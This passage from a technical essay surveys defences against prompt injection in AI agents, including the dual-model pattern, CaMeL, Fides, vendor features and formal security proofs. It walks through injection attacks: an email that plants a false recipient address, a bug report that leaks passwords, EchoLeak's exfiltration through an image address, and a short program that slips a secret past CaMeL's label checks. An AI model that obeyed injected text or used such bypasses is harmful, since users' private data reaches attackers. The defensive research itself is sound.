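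The forwarding instruction works only if the model treats data as a command. Training a model to ignore injected instructions cannot prevent the false-address attack, however, because the model takes the address from the email while doing exactly what the user asked. A careful human assistant would make the same mistake without some other record of Bob's address.

### Two early designs

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes material between them. When the privileged model requests Bob's email, the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged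 model can then instruct the controller to run the quarantined model on $VAR1 to find an address. The controller stores the address as $VAR2 and, when instructed, sends a report to it.

The instruction to forward the inbox now reaches only a model that cannot send anything. But the false address ends up in $VAR2, so the controller sends the report to the attacker. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw two years later. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" when he proposed it, partly because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

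*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) describes a rule-checking analyser that could stop both attacks with a rule such as "send nothing after reading an outside email", but that rule would also block the user's task. To distinguish a good address from a bad one, the system needs to track where the address came from as well as what the agent has done so far.

### Six patterns that restrict the agent

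Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six ways to build an agent with less freedom than a general-purpose one.

| Pattern | Restriction | A task it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Giving a shop's customer a link to their last order |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Sending today's calendar to a named manager |
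| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns only a constrained value, such as yes or no | Finding this month's invoices among many files |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only by variable name | Choosing a hotel from descriptions that outsiders wrote |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before outside data arrives | Reformatting a calendar and then sending it |
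| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Quoting a car price to a customer who tries to inject a discount |

Plan-then-execute suits the report task well. The plan is to read Bob's latest email, open the report and send it to an address still to be filled in. Forwarding the inbox is not in the plan, so the agent cannot do it. But the agent fills in the address after reading the email, so an injection in the email can supply the attacker's address. In the calendar example, the user names the manager, so the recipient is already in the plan and an injection can alter only the body of the message.

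Let *u* be the user's request and *d* the outside data. The model computes a list of tools *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ from *u* alone, and ordinary code then calls them in that order. Each tool's arguments may depend on both *u* and *d*, so changing *d* can change the arguments but not the list. This guarantee assumes that the request is trustworthy, that the code running the plan is correct, and that the tools do only what their descriptions state. It is weaker for a program with branches, because *d* may then determine which branch runs, although it still cannot add a call that the program lacks.

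How much protection this gives depends on the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only "find" and "move". An injection could still make the assistant use those two commands to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Map-reduce controls the arguments more tightly by limiting what the isolated model can return. Text in a malicious file can make the model classify that file as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats other files. This does not help with the report, because a field that accepts any well-formed email address will accept the attacker's. Context minimisation does not help either, because it protects against hostile requests and the request here is legitimate.

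For a software-engineering agent, the safest design in the collection uses a quarantined model to convert outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the code's functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The agent that writes code receives only that description, without any explanations or examples. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it unlikely that an injection would survive the conversion, but they do not prove it. A defensive code reviewer could be split in a similar way, with an isolated model that reads the proposed change and returns only "flaw" or "no flaw" and a line number. A hostile comment above the copying loop could then make the verdict wrong, but it could not approve the change or leak a password.

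They mainly advise building agents for particular applications and combining patterns. They doubt that general-purpose agents based on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the false address in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. It keeps Willison's two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs one step at a time. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the report, the program might be:

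```
email   = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_isolated_model("Where should the report go?", email, EmailAddress)
report  = open_file("quarterly report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one recording the value's sources and the other recording who may read it. The variable *email* comes from an untrusted source. The interpreter computes *address* from *email*, so it tags *address* with the same untrusted source, even if the address looks harmless. The tags on *report* might name the user's own files as the source and the finance team as the permitted readers.

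Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". For a similar task, Willison gives a policy that always allows reading mail but allows sending it only to a trusted recipient. The attacker's address comes from the email and is not on the user's list of known addresses, so the interpreter refuses to send the report or asks the user to approve it. An attacker could still get the report sent to the wrong colleague by naming someone else on the list, because the interpreter would then send it without asking the user.

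CaMeL therefore guarantees that, whatever the email contains, the interpreter makes only calls that appear in the program, and makes each one only if the tool's policy accepts it. The guarantee depends on the user's request, the interpreter, the policies, the tags that tools put on their data, and the tools whose output counts as trusted. It holds even if the attacker fully controls the quarantined model. The privileged model does not have to resist injections from the email, because it never reads it. But it could still write a bad program that attaches the wrong report, and a policy that checks only the recipient would allow the call.

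Protection depends heavily on the choice of policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a CaMeL-style example in which the agent extracts a recipient from an untrusted email. The policy requires a trusted subject and body but does not restrict the recipient. An injection cannot change the text of that message, but the same policy would allow an injection to send our report to the attacker. The tags would correctly mark the address as untrusted, but no rule would check them.

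Tags can also miss information revealed by the program's decisions. Suppose the program sends one of two fixed messages depending on whether a private file contains a certain name. Neither message contains private text, yet the recipient learns whether the name is there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms with machine-checked proofs that tags that follow only data are not enough for some plans.

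Nikolaou and colleagues identify two further limits of CaMeL. Its policies apply to one call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". CaMeL also checks them only when the program reaches the call. In one of their examples, a security team's agent has to analyse an alert and then disconnect the affected machine, which requires approval from the incident-response team. If the program contains no approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only after the analysis is done. Their extension checks the program before it runs and sends any violation back to the privileged model for repair. It may reject some safe programs, because it does not track exactly how many times each loop will run.

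### Fides

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides for agents that choose one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first. It uses information-flow control, which labels data, carries the labels through the computation and enforces rules based on them. Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted, depending on its source) and a confidentiality label (public or secret).

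When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Combining trusted secret data with untrusted public data gives untrusted secret data. The labels can also be sets of people. Only people who could read both of two documents may read anything derived from them, so Fides takes the intersection of the two sets of readers. For integrity, it takes the union of the sets of possible writers, since any of them may have influenced the result. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads one email shared by Alex and Priya and another shared by Alex and Marco. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own.

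A simple agent with labels soon gets stuck because, once it reads Bob's email, everything in the model's input counts as untrusted, and so does every action the model proposes afterwards. Fides avoids this. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name, so the conversation remains trusted. When the model later uses the variable in a tool call, Fides substitutes the real value, with its original label, just before the policy check.

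Here is the report task in Fides:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and public.
2. The agent fetches Bob's email. The body is untrusted, so Fides stores it in a variable.
3. The main model asks an isolated model to extract the address. The answer goes into a second variable, also untrusted.
4. The agent opens the report, which only the finance team may read.
5. The main model requests an email with the second variable as its recipient and the report as its attachment.

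The result depends on the rule for sending email, and Costa and colleagues give more than one. Their basic integrity rule allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted, so it blocks the report because the recipient is untrusted. They also suggest a more flexible rule for messages, which allows untrusted text in the body but still blocks the report because it requires a trusted recipient. A separate confidentiality rule allows data to be sent only to its permitted readers, and it blocks the report because the attacker is not on the finance team.

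However, the rule that Costa and colleagues used for sending email in their tests is more permissive. It allows an email if the recipients may read its contents and it contains no untrusted link. If that check fails, it still allows the email as long as the agent decided to send it in a trusted conversation, whatever the labels on the arguments, because a user who asks for a document to go outside the company probably means it. But this user meant the report to go to Bob. Fides hid the email from the main model, which protects the model but also keeps the conversation trusted, so this rule would let the report go to the attacker. If the main model had read the address, the conversation would have become untrusted and the same rule would have blocked the report.

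Fides also lets the agent reveal hidden data. The agent can open a variable, which makes the conversation as restricted as the variable's contents, or it can ask the isolated model a question with a limited set of answers and open only the answer. Fides adds the type of answer to the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an injected instruction. A policy can therefore accept a single untrusted bit where it would reject untrusted text.

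The agent could therefore send the report more safely by giving the isolated model four approved addresses and asking which one appears in the email. The answer carries two bits, and an attacker could at worst choose the wrong approved recipient. A policy that allows such answers should also limit how many the agent may open, since a hundred yes-or-no answers carry a hundred bits. Costa and colleagues left the limited-answer feature out of the version they tested because few of their test tasks needed it.

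The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues give is called explicit secrecy. For any sequence of tool calls that the agent makes, running it on two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secret parts gives results with the same public parts. So secret data cannot flow into public places once the sequence is fixed. The sequence itself may still depend on secrets, so an observer who sees which tools the agent calls might learn something. A stronger property called noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive, because the agent could hardly write anything public after reading a secret.

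The guarantee assumes that labels are correct, that tools pass them on properly, and that user messages, settings and tool descriptions can be trusted. It does not cover side channels such as timing, or the permissive email rule, which deliberately lets secrets out of trusted conversations. It also does not ensure that the agent's answers are true. For example, an email could contain an instruction to write an empty summary. If the isolated model followed it, Fides would label the summary as untrusted but still deliver it.

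| Design and rule | Forwarding the inbox | Sending the report to the false address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Succeeds if the model obeys | Succeeds |
| Plan then execute | Fails: not in the plan | Succeeds |
| CaMeL, trusted recipients only | Fails: not in the program | Fails unless the user approves it |
| Fides, trusted recipients only | Fails: the main model never reads the instruction | Fails |
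| Fides, permissive rule for email | Fails: the main model never reads the instruction | Succeeds if the address stays hidden |

### Writing policies and labelling tools

The table shows how much of the protection comes from a few lines of policy. *SPA* (2026) makes the same point about systems with detailed policies for each tool, whose guarantees depend on people writing each policy correctly and completely. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and still finds the permission system of Amazon's cloud hard to think through, is uneasy about this.

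Existing tools also need new code, because most return unlabelled data. To connect an ordinary tool server to Microsoft's labelling software, Microsoft says a developer has to define the structure of each tool's output, write a function for each tool that carries labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy for each tool. Some of this work can be avoided if the server declares, for example, that a tool only reads data and never contacts the outside world, because the software can then apply a cautious default.

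Labels can be wrong too. GitHub labels everything from a private repository as trusted, which is convenient but risky if an employee has pasted an outsider's bug report there. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. They also mention upgrading a document to trusted after an injection detector has passed it, which would make the guarantee only as reliable as the detector.

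Agents that work together need to pass along labels showing which text is untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection that starts in a database and passes from one agent to another. If the first agent's summary arrives without a label, the second has no reason to treat it as untrusted.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Some tasks require the agent to read outside text before it can know what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer would solve it whatever the data contains. Sending the report is data-independent, because the agent always reads, extracts and sends. "Check my email for a meeting request and add it to my calendar if there is one" is data-dependent, because the agent takes the last step only if it finds a request.

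The isolated model can answer that question with a yes or no, but it cannot when the text itself contains the instructions. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that face injections. Only 5% of the office tasks were data-dependent in this way, compared with about 43% of those in banking and in the chat program Slack. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The security system treats both genuine and forged bills as untrusted text that would start a payment.

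*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation. This will often be true of defensive agents. An agent that triages a bug report usually has to follow the reporter's steps to reproduce the crash, and one that installs a patch has to follow the vendor's instructions. Blocking those steps would make the agent useless, so the safer option is to let it carry them out in a sandbox that contains no passwords and has no route to the real system.

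An agent that operates a computer through its screen has a similar problem, because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for expected situations, and an isolated vision model identifies what is on the screen. An attacker who controls a web page can still influence which branch runs, and the plan may have no branch for an unexpected screen.

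Restrictive labels also tend to spread as work goes on, a problem known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied it by simulating networks of agents, without running any language models. The researchers generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and measured the share of calls that involved sensitive labels. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, and so did using more agents. But more agents can mean far more links to monitor, since five fully connected agents have 10 links and twenty have 190.

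No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. Their measure probably overstates the harm, because a policy may still allow a call that involves sensitive data. The measure also leaves out the variables and limited answers that Fides uses to keep labels from spreading.

### Asking the user

When a policy blocks a call, the system can give up or ask the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Microsoft now cites users' loss of vigilance as a reason to ask fewer questions. Even experts make mistakes when they are tired. In 2025 the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

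In the report task, the user may have asked the agent to find Bob's address because they did not know it. If so, they cannot properly answer a dialog that only asks "Send the report to this address?" The dialog would be more useful if it said that the address came from an email and does not match the one in the user's contacts. Microsoft's designs partly do this, with dialogs that can show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access.

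Other researchers want agents to recover from a blocked action without asking for approval. *APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works for the agent-security company Archestra, proposes a set of permitted steps that could make the action acceptable. For the report, one such step might be to look Bob up in the company directory, which would give the agent a trusted address that no one would need to approve.

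### Products that use these designs

Microsoft has gone furthest of the three large companies whose products are compared here. According to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), Fides is an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and developers have to switch it on. The announcement's example is an attack much like the one on the code reviewer, in which a public bug report contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but its contents are labelled private, so the framework refuses to post them in public.

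If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as trusted and public by default, so a missing label removes protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. It has also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's tool server and to add an experimental option to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The option enforces policies for only some of GitHub's tools and does not yet support other servers.

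Google has adopted part of the idea in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the browser's agent proposes. Parker says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so a web page cannot inject instructions into it directly. But the main model still both reads web pages and chooses the actions, a combination that CaMeL prevents. The critic is also a language model, so its approval does not prove that an action is safe. In the report task, it could recognise that forwarding the inbox does not serve the user's goal. It would be less likely to catch the false address, because it cannot check the address against the email.

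Chrome adds firmer limits around the two models. The design restricts the agent to websites relevant to its task, and ordinary code checks whether web addresses generated by the model contain private data. The agent also tries to pause for the user's permission before it sends a message or makes a payment. The first release had a simpler version of the website limits, without a separate list of sites that the agent could read but not act on. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the critic as a core part of Chrome's defences.

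OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT removes capabilities instead of tracking data. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the mode limits data theft by restricting outgoing network requests, but does not stop injections from reaching the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, users lose agent mode, deep research and live browsing. OpenAI does not promise that data cannot escape, and it names connected apps as a remaining risk. It advises administrators to enable apps that can write data only if they are confident that nobody untrusted will see the results. An email app does not meet this condition if an attacker can choose the recipient.

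## Machine-checked theorems about agents and the limits of proof

An administrator who follows OpenAI's advice about email apps has to judge what an attacker could learn or change through them. A proof requires stating that judgement exactly. The classical way to state it is noninterference, which the designers of Fides considered too restrictive for an agent.

### Why useful agents violate noninterference

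Let *s* be the user's private data, *a* everything the attacker sends to the agent, and *O*(*s*, *a*) everything the attacker then observes. The agent keeps secrets in the sense of noninterference if, for all *s*, *s*′ and *a*:

*O*(*s*, *a*) = *O*(*s*′, *a*)

This means the attacker observes the same thing whatever the private data is, and so learns nothing about it. A matching condition ensures that the attacker's text has no effect on what the agent does. It requires that *E*(*u*, *a*) = *E*(*u*, *a*′) for all *u*, *a* and *a*′, where *u* is the trusted input, *a* and *a*′ are any two texts the attacker might supply, and *E*(*u*, *a*) is the list of payments, messages and deletions that the agent carries out.

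Suppose Alice tells an assistant to answer every emailed meeting request with her free times. An assistant that does exactly what she wants breaks both conditions. It gives different replies to the same request depending on whether she is free on Monday or Tuesday, which breaks the first, and it replies to meeting requests but ignores other mail, which breaks the second.

The traditional remedy is to write exceptions. A declassification policy names the private data that may go out, and an endorsement names the untrusted data that may influence trusted actions. But somebody has to write these exceptions for each task, and agents receive new tasks all the time.

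### LLMbda, a language that tracks every label

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, keep noninterference and make every exception a visible step in the program. They present LLMbda, the small programming language behind the earlier example of a policy that left the recipient unchecked. They designed it partly because existing systems can lose track of labels. CaMeL refuses to send an email from inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance, but a program like this one gets round the check:

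```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets *tmp* to False and CaMeL marks *tmp* as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so *rich* stays True and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, *rich* becomes False and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high or low, even though every check has passed. The trick dates from the 1970s, and it works on any monitor that updates labels only on the branch the program takes.

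The ordinary Python code around CaMeL's interpreter creates a second leak because it starts a new attempt when a policy blocks the last one. Whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret. One failure reveals at most one bit, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions, so that a program can send a prompt to a model, receive the response, copy the conversation for a side task, and clear the conversation. A response may be code, which the interpreter then runs. Values carry labels for trust and secrecy, which combine much as they do in Fides, and the conversation has a label too. If a program tells the model in a public conversation that *x* is false, and then tries to correct this only if some secret is true, the interpreter stops at the correction.

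The main theorem has to allow for chance, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Take two starting points that differ only in values hidden from some observer. Let *μ*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) be the probabilities that a run from each starting point finishes with a result that looks like *x* to that observer. The theorem guarantees that some function *ω* satisfies:

*μ*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) for every *x*, with the values of *ω* adding up to at most 1

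If the balance is low, suppose the agent answers "done" with probability 0.5 and "try later" with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. If the balance is high, those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The theorem permits this difference because the larger probabilities for each answer, 0.5 and 0.3, add up to 0.8, which is less than 1. It would rule out an agent that always finishes and answers "done" with probability 0.9 when the balance is low and 0.1 when it is high, and "try later" the rest of the time, because the larger probabilities would add up to 1.8. When every run finishes, the probability of each answer must be the same for both balances. When some runs don't finish, half the sum of the gaps between the probabilities for each answer can be at most the average chance of not finishing across the two balances. In the first example, half the sum of the gaps is 0.1 and the average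 chance of not finishing is 0.3.

A run that stops because it would break a policy counts as not finishing. The theorem therefore allows an observer to learn something from an agent's stopping, and an attacker who could start many runs and watch for failures might learn a good deal. The theorem also does not cover how long a run takes.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label means the observer can't see it, and substitutes a dummy value. This version gives the same probabilities from both starting points because it never uses the hidden values. It also reaches each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does, so its probabilities can serve as *ω*. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument. The result holds for every program in the language, including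 code that the model writes during a run, no matter what an attacker can make the model write.

A program can override a label with an "endorse" command. For example, an agent might ask a model to sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories, check that the answer is on the list and endorse it as the subject line of a reply. As with the limited answers in Fides, an attacker can then choose only among those eight subjects. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the protection of secrets. Endorsing does weaken the protection of actions: an agent that must pay whatever bill it finds in a file has to endorse the file's contents, so it will also pay a forged bill.

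The interpreter that calls the model is part of the Lean development. A third theorem shows that the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability that the language's definition assigns, provided the model's responses are independent draws from a fixed distribution for each conversation. Garby and colleagues believe this is the first working agent software with such a proof. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network, or real tools and data sources, which the current version simulates inside the program. Connecting real ones would still require correct labels and policies.

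### Comparison with an agent that never obeys the attacker

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Brijesh Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replaces the task-by-task exceptions with a comparison between the real agent and an imaginary reference agent. Both have the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either reads untrusted text. The reference agent's model reads untrusted text as data but never obeys it.

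A leak is a pair of runs with different secrets in which the attacker sends the same content and observes different things. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak with secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂, the reference agent also has a leak with the same two secrets. The attacker may need to send the reference agent different content to produce that leak.

Alice's assistant is acceptable because of that last allowance. An email with the instruction "send your calendar" makes the real agent disclose the calendar, but an ordinary meeting request would make the reference agent disclose it too. If the assistant also held a password-reset code and an injection made it add the code to its reply, it would fail the test, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

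The allowance can also be too permissive. Suppose an agent answers yes or no when someone guesses a four-digit PIN, and an injection makes it send the PIN itself. The definition accepts this leak because, for any two possible PINs, the reference agent would answer a guess of the first differently depending on which PIN was correct. But the hijacked agent reveals all four digits, while a single run of the reference agent reveals only whether one guess is right. Dongol therefore defines a stricter, uniform version, in which the input to the reference agent must not depend on the secrets.

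The main positive result is the fence theorem. A fence is a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. An agent with a fence is relatively secure under every plan, whatever text its model wrongly treats as an instruction. The proof pairs each step of the real agent with a step of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits, so the attacker observes the same thing from both. The fenced agent therefore also satisfies the stricter version.

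If an agent's task is to send a report to the address in Bob's email, a fence would withdraw the email tool just when the agent needed it. The definition doesn't count this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and also fails at the task. A monitor that denies every call therefore counts as perfectly secure.

Dongol used the definition to test 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. Some verdicts depend on the order of just two or three steps.

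| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the email tool before reading untrusted text | Secure | Injected messages come too late |
| Lock it after reading untrusted text but before reading a new secret | Leaks | An injection can send private data already in memory |
| Allow one message, and send it before reading untrusted text | Secure against injected messages | The allowance is used up |
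| Ask Alice to approve the use of the email tool | Leaks | An injected message can use her approval first |
| Ask Alice to approve the exact message | Secure except for timing | The message leaves one step early if private data happens to match it |
| Mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it | Leaks | The attacker is assumed to control what the model obeys |
| Use two models and block private values from outgoing messages | Secure | The monitor also blocks the honest reply |

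An agent with two tools can be insecure even if it would be secure with either one alone. For example, an email summariser is secure if it can only read mail or only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. Failed proofs are useful because each one yields a concrete test, consisting of two secrets, one attacker input and the observation that distinguishes the secrets.

The fence theorem holds only under many conditions. Each injection must cause a single tool call, and the model must obey on a schedule fixed in advance, not one that depends on a secret. Every call and every read must pass through the monitor, and the attacker must not notice denied calls. The attacker must also be unable to write to a trusted source, which excludes a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations. The theorem does not cover timing. It also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches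 the attacker between reads, so it may not rule out an agent revealing a secret by sending one message more or fewer.

This approach requires a plan fixed in advance. Many defensive agents have no such plan because they decide what to do next after reading, for example, a crash report, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

### Hijacking without a leak

An injection can also make an agent do something harmful without revealing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to such cases. Each run's record lists its trusted inputs and actions in the order they occur. If two runs of the real agent have the same trusted inputs but different records, the reference agent must be able to produce each of those records, possibly after reading different untrusted text.

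Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that adds a second payment to Mallory fails the test, because the reference agent makes only one payment. An injection that deletes Bob's email also fails. An injection that delays the payment until after the user has cancelled it fails because the record includes the order of events. But an injection that changes the payee to Mallory passes, since the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named Mallory.

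By the same reasoning, relative security permits the false-address attack. The reference agent obeys no injected instructions, but it would still take the attacker's address from the forged email and send the report there. Dongol treats an attack that works on the reference agent as a weakness that designers should fix in the plan. This position is consistent, but a buyer who hears that an agent is "relatively secure" might expect more. CaMeL and Fides can enforce a rule that allows only trusted recipients, which would block the report.

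Separate tests for leaks and for actions can miss an attack, because one reference run might match the leak and another the action. Dongol therefore adds relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to match both. In one test case, a support desk's model checks customers' credentials. An injection that makes the model accept anyone passes the two separate tests but fails the combined one.

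### An argument that agents must sometimes fail

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that some attacks contain no instruction that the agent could disregard. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether that claim is true. A design that cuts the agent off from all outside claims will also make it ignore genuine approvals.

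Their theorem considers one action and two situations. The action is appropriate in the first situation but not in the second, which an attacker has made look like the first. The key premise is that after all available checks the agent has exactly the same information in both, so it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p* in the first situation and *p* in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

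The algebra is trivial, and the result depends on whether such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that such pairs exist in any particular deployment, and they accept that a trusted check would separate the two situations, as a company directory with Bob's real address would for the report. They argue informally that attackers can always invent new contexts and that each check covers only some of them.

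The theorem applies to anything that turns the available information into a decision, whether a model or a system-level component such as a monitor or CaMeL's interpreter. It doesn't contradict the theorems about LLMbda or fences, which guarantee that certain flows are blocked but not that every legitimate action is allowed. For example, a rule that allows only known recipients sets *p* to zero for any new address, so it blocks genuine new addresses as well as forged ones.

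Always refusing can be the right choice. Suppose one such email in 1,000 is forged, a wrongly blocked report costs 10 dollars and a stolen one costs 100,000. Always sending then costs an average of 100 dollars per email, and always refusing costs about 10. With a less sensitive document, always sending could cost less.

The accompanying experiments are narrower than the theorem because they tested models with an email tool and no isolation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write deceptive emails to another, revising them up to 15 times in each of three attempts. The target sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. A system that tracks sources would record that the quotation arrived in an outsider's email, so the high success rate is weak evidence against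 such systems.

### Definitions that researchers could share

These guarantees are hard to rank. Alice's calendar reply would be a leak under LLMbda's theorem unless the program made an explicit exception, but it is allowed under relative security. LLMbda's theorem does not take into account whether a run finishes, and the fence theorem does not take into account some differences in the number of messages. Dongol also shows that satisfying a fixed policy of the kind Fides enforces neither implies relative security nor follows from it.

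Some security researchers therefore think the missing step is to agree on definitions, as cryptographers did. Cryptographers once proposed ciphers on intuition and trusted them until somebody broke them. Their field became more rigorous when they agreed to define security as a game, with rules for what the attacker may see and do and what counts as winning. A system is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. A similar game for AI could let the attacker inspect the model, tamper with its training data or insert text into its input. The attacker would win by causing an unacceptable result.

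In cryptography, a computer can usually decide who won a security game, for example by checking whether the attacker guessed a hidden bit, but no program can decide in general whether an AI system's answer is helpful and harmless. Designers using a shared game would still have to state which powers they grant the attacker, and a computer can decide the outcome for a narrow rule such as "send reports only to addresses in the directory".

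### The falling cost of proof

Formal proof long took too much work to be used on most software, as the years spent on seL4 suggest. Guo and colleagues note that experts also have to step in when a verification attempt fails. In the early work they reviewed, language models took over parts of this work, such as suggesting invariants.

By autumn 2026, AI was producing many complete machine-checked proofs. Dongol's first paper rests on about 31,600 lines of Isabelle, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs. The follow-up, from November 2026, adds roughly 22,700 lines. Isabelle rejects any step that does not follow, so the model need not be reliable. Proof-writing, like exploit-writing, also suits reinforcement learning because a computer can score each attempt.

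Dongol still had to compare every definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle counterpart by hand, because a proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from its assumptions but not that it is the statement people wanted.

### What remains hard

The faulty copying loop shows how easily a specification can fall short. The specification has to forbid writes past byte 63 and also require a correct copy of every name of up to 64 characters. Somebody also has to decide what happens to longer names. If the program cuts them off, two users may end up with the same name, and one might gain access to the other's files. A proof that the program cuts off names correctly would not prevent this.

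The problem is worse for agents because their tasks are less precisely defined. Relative integrity takes the plan as its specification, so an agent can satisfy it while following a mistaken plan. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice says would satisfy the property, because the attacker's text has not changed its behaviour.

The proof also depends on an accurate model of the agent's surroundings. In an attack called EchoLeak, an email instructed Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's software fetched the image, it sent the data to the attacker. A model that treats displaying an answer as harmless would miss this leak. The fence theorem explicitly assumes that the model is accurate, and engineers have to make sure that this is true for the real product.

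Making proofs easier to produce should help most with maintenance. If programmers speed up the copying loop without changing its purpose, an AI system can look for a new proof that the loop meets the old specification. If the purpose changes, people have to revise the specification, and an outdated one can still have a valid proof. Garby and colleagues guard against a related problem by generating the formal statements in their paper from the Lean code, so that the statements cannot differ from the code.

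The neural network is the hardest part to verify, and both lines of work avoid doing so by assuming that the attacker chooses how the model misbehaves. This makes the guarantees robust, but they cannot cover the quality of the model's work. For example, no such proof could show that a code-reviewing agent will notice the faulty comparison in the copying loop.

Guo and colleagues' suggestion of verifying the AI component and the ordinary code separately runs into the same difficulty. Dongol's theorem divides the proof this way, with one set of conditions for the agent and another for the monitor, so that a single proof about the monitor covers every plan. The split works because the agent's conditions require so little of the model. A stronger condition would be that the model never treats anything in text that a filter has cleaned as an instruction. Dongol shows that an agent that meets this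 condition behaves exactly like the reference agent. But for an ordinary language model the condition is an assumption, and proving it would mean reasoning about the network's response to every text the filter might let through.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A broader proposal, which its supporters call guaranteed safe AI, would extend proof to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will meet the specification in the model. Supporters accept bounds on the probability of harm where certainty is impossible, and they expect AI to help build the models.

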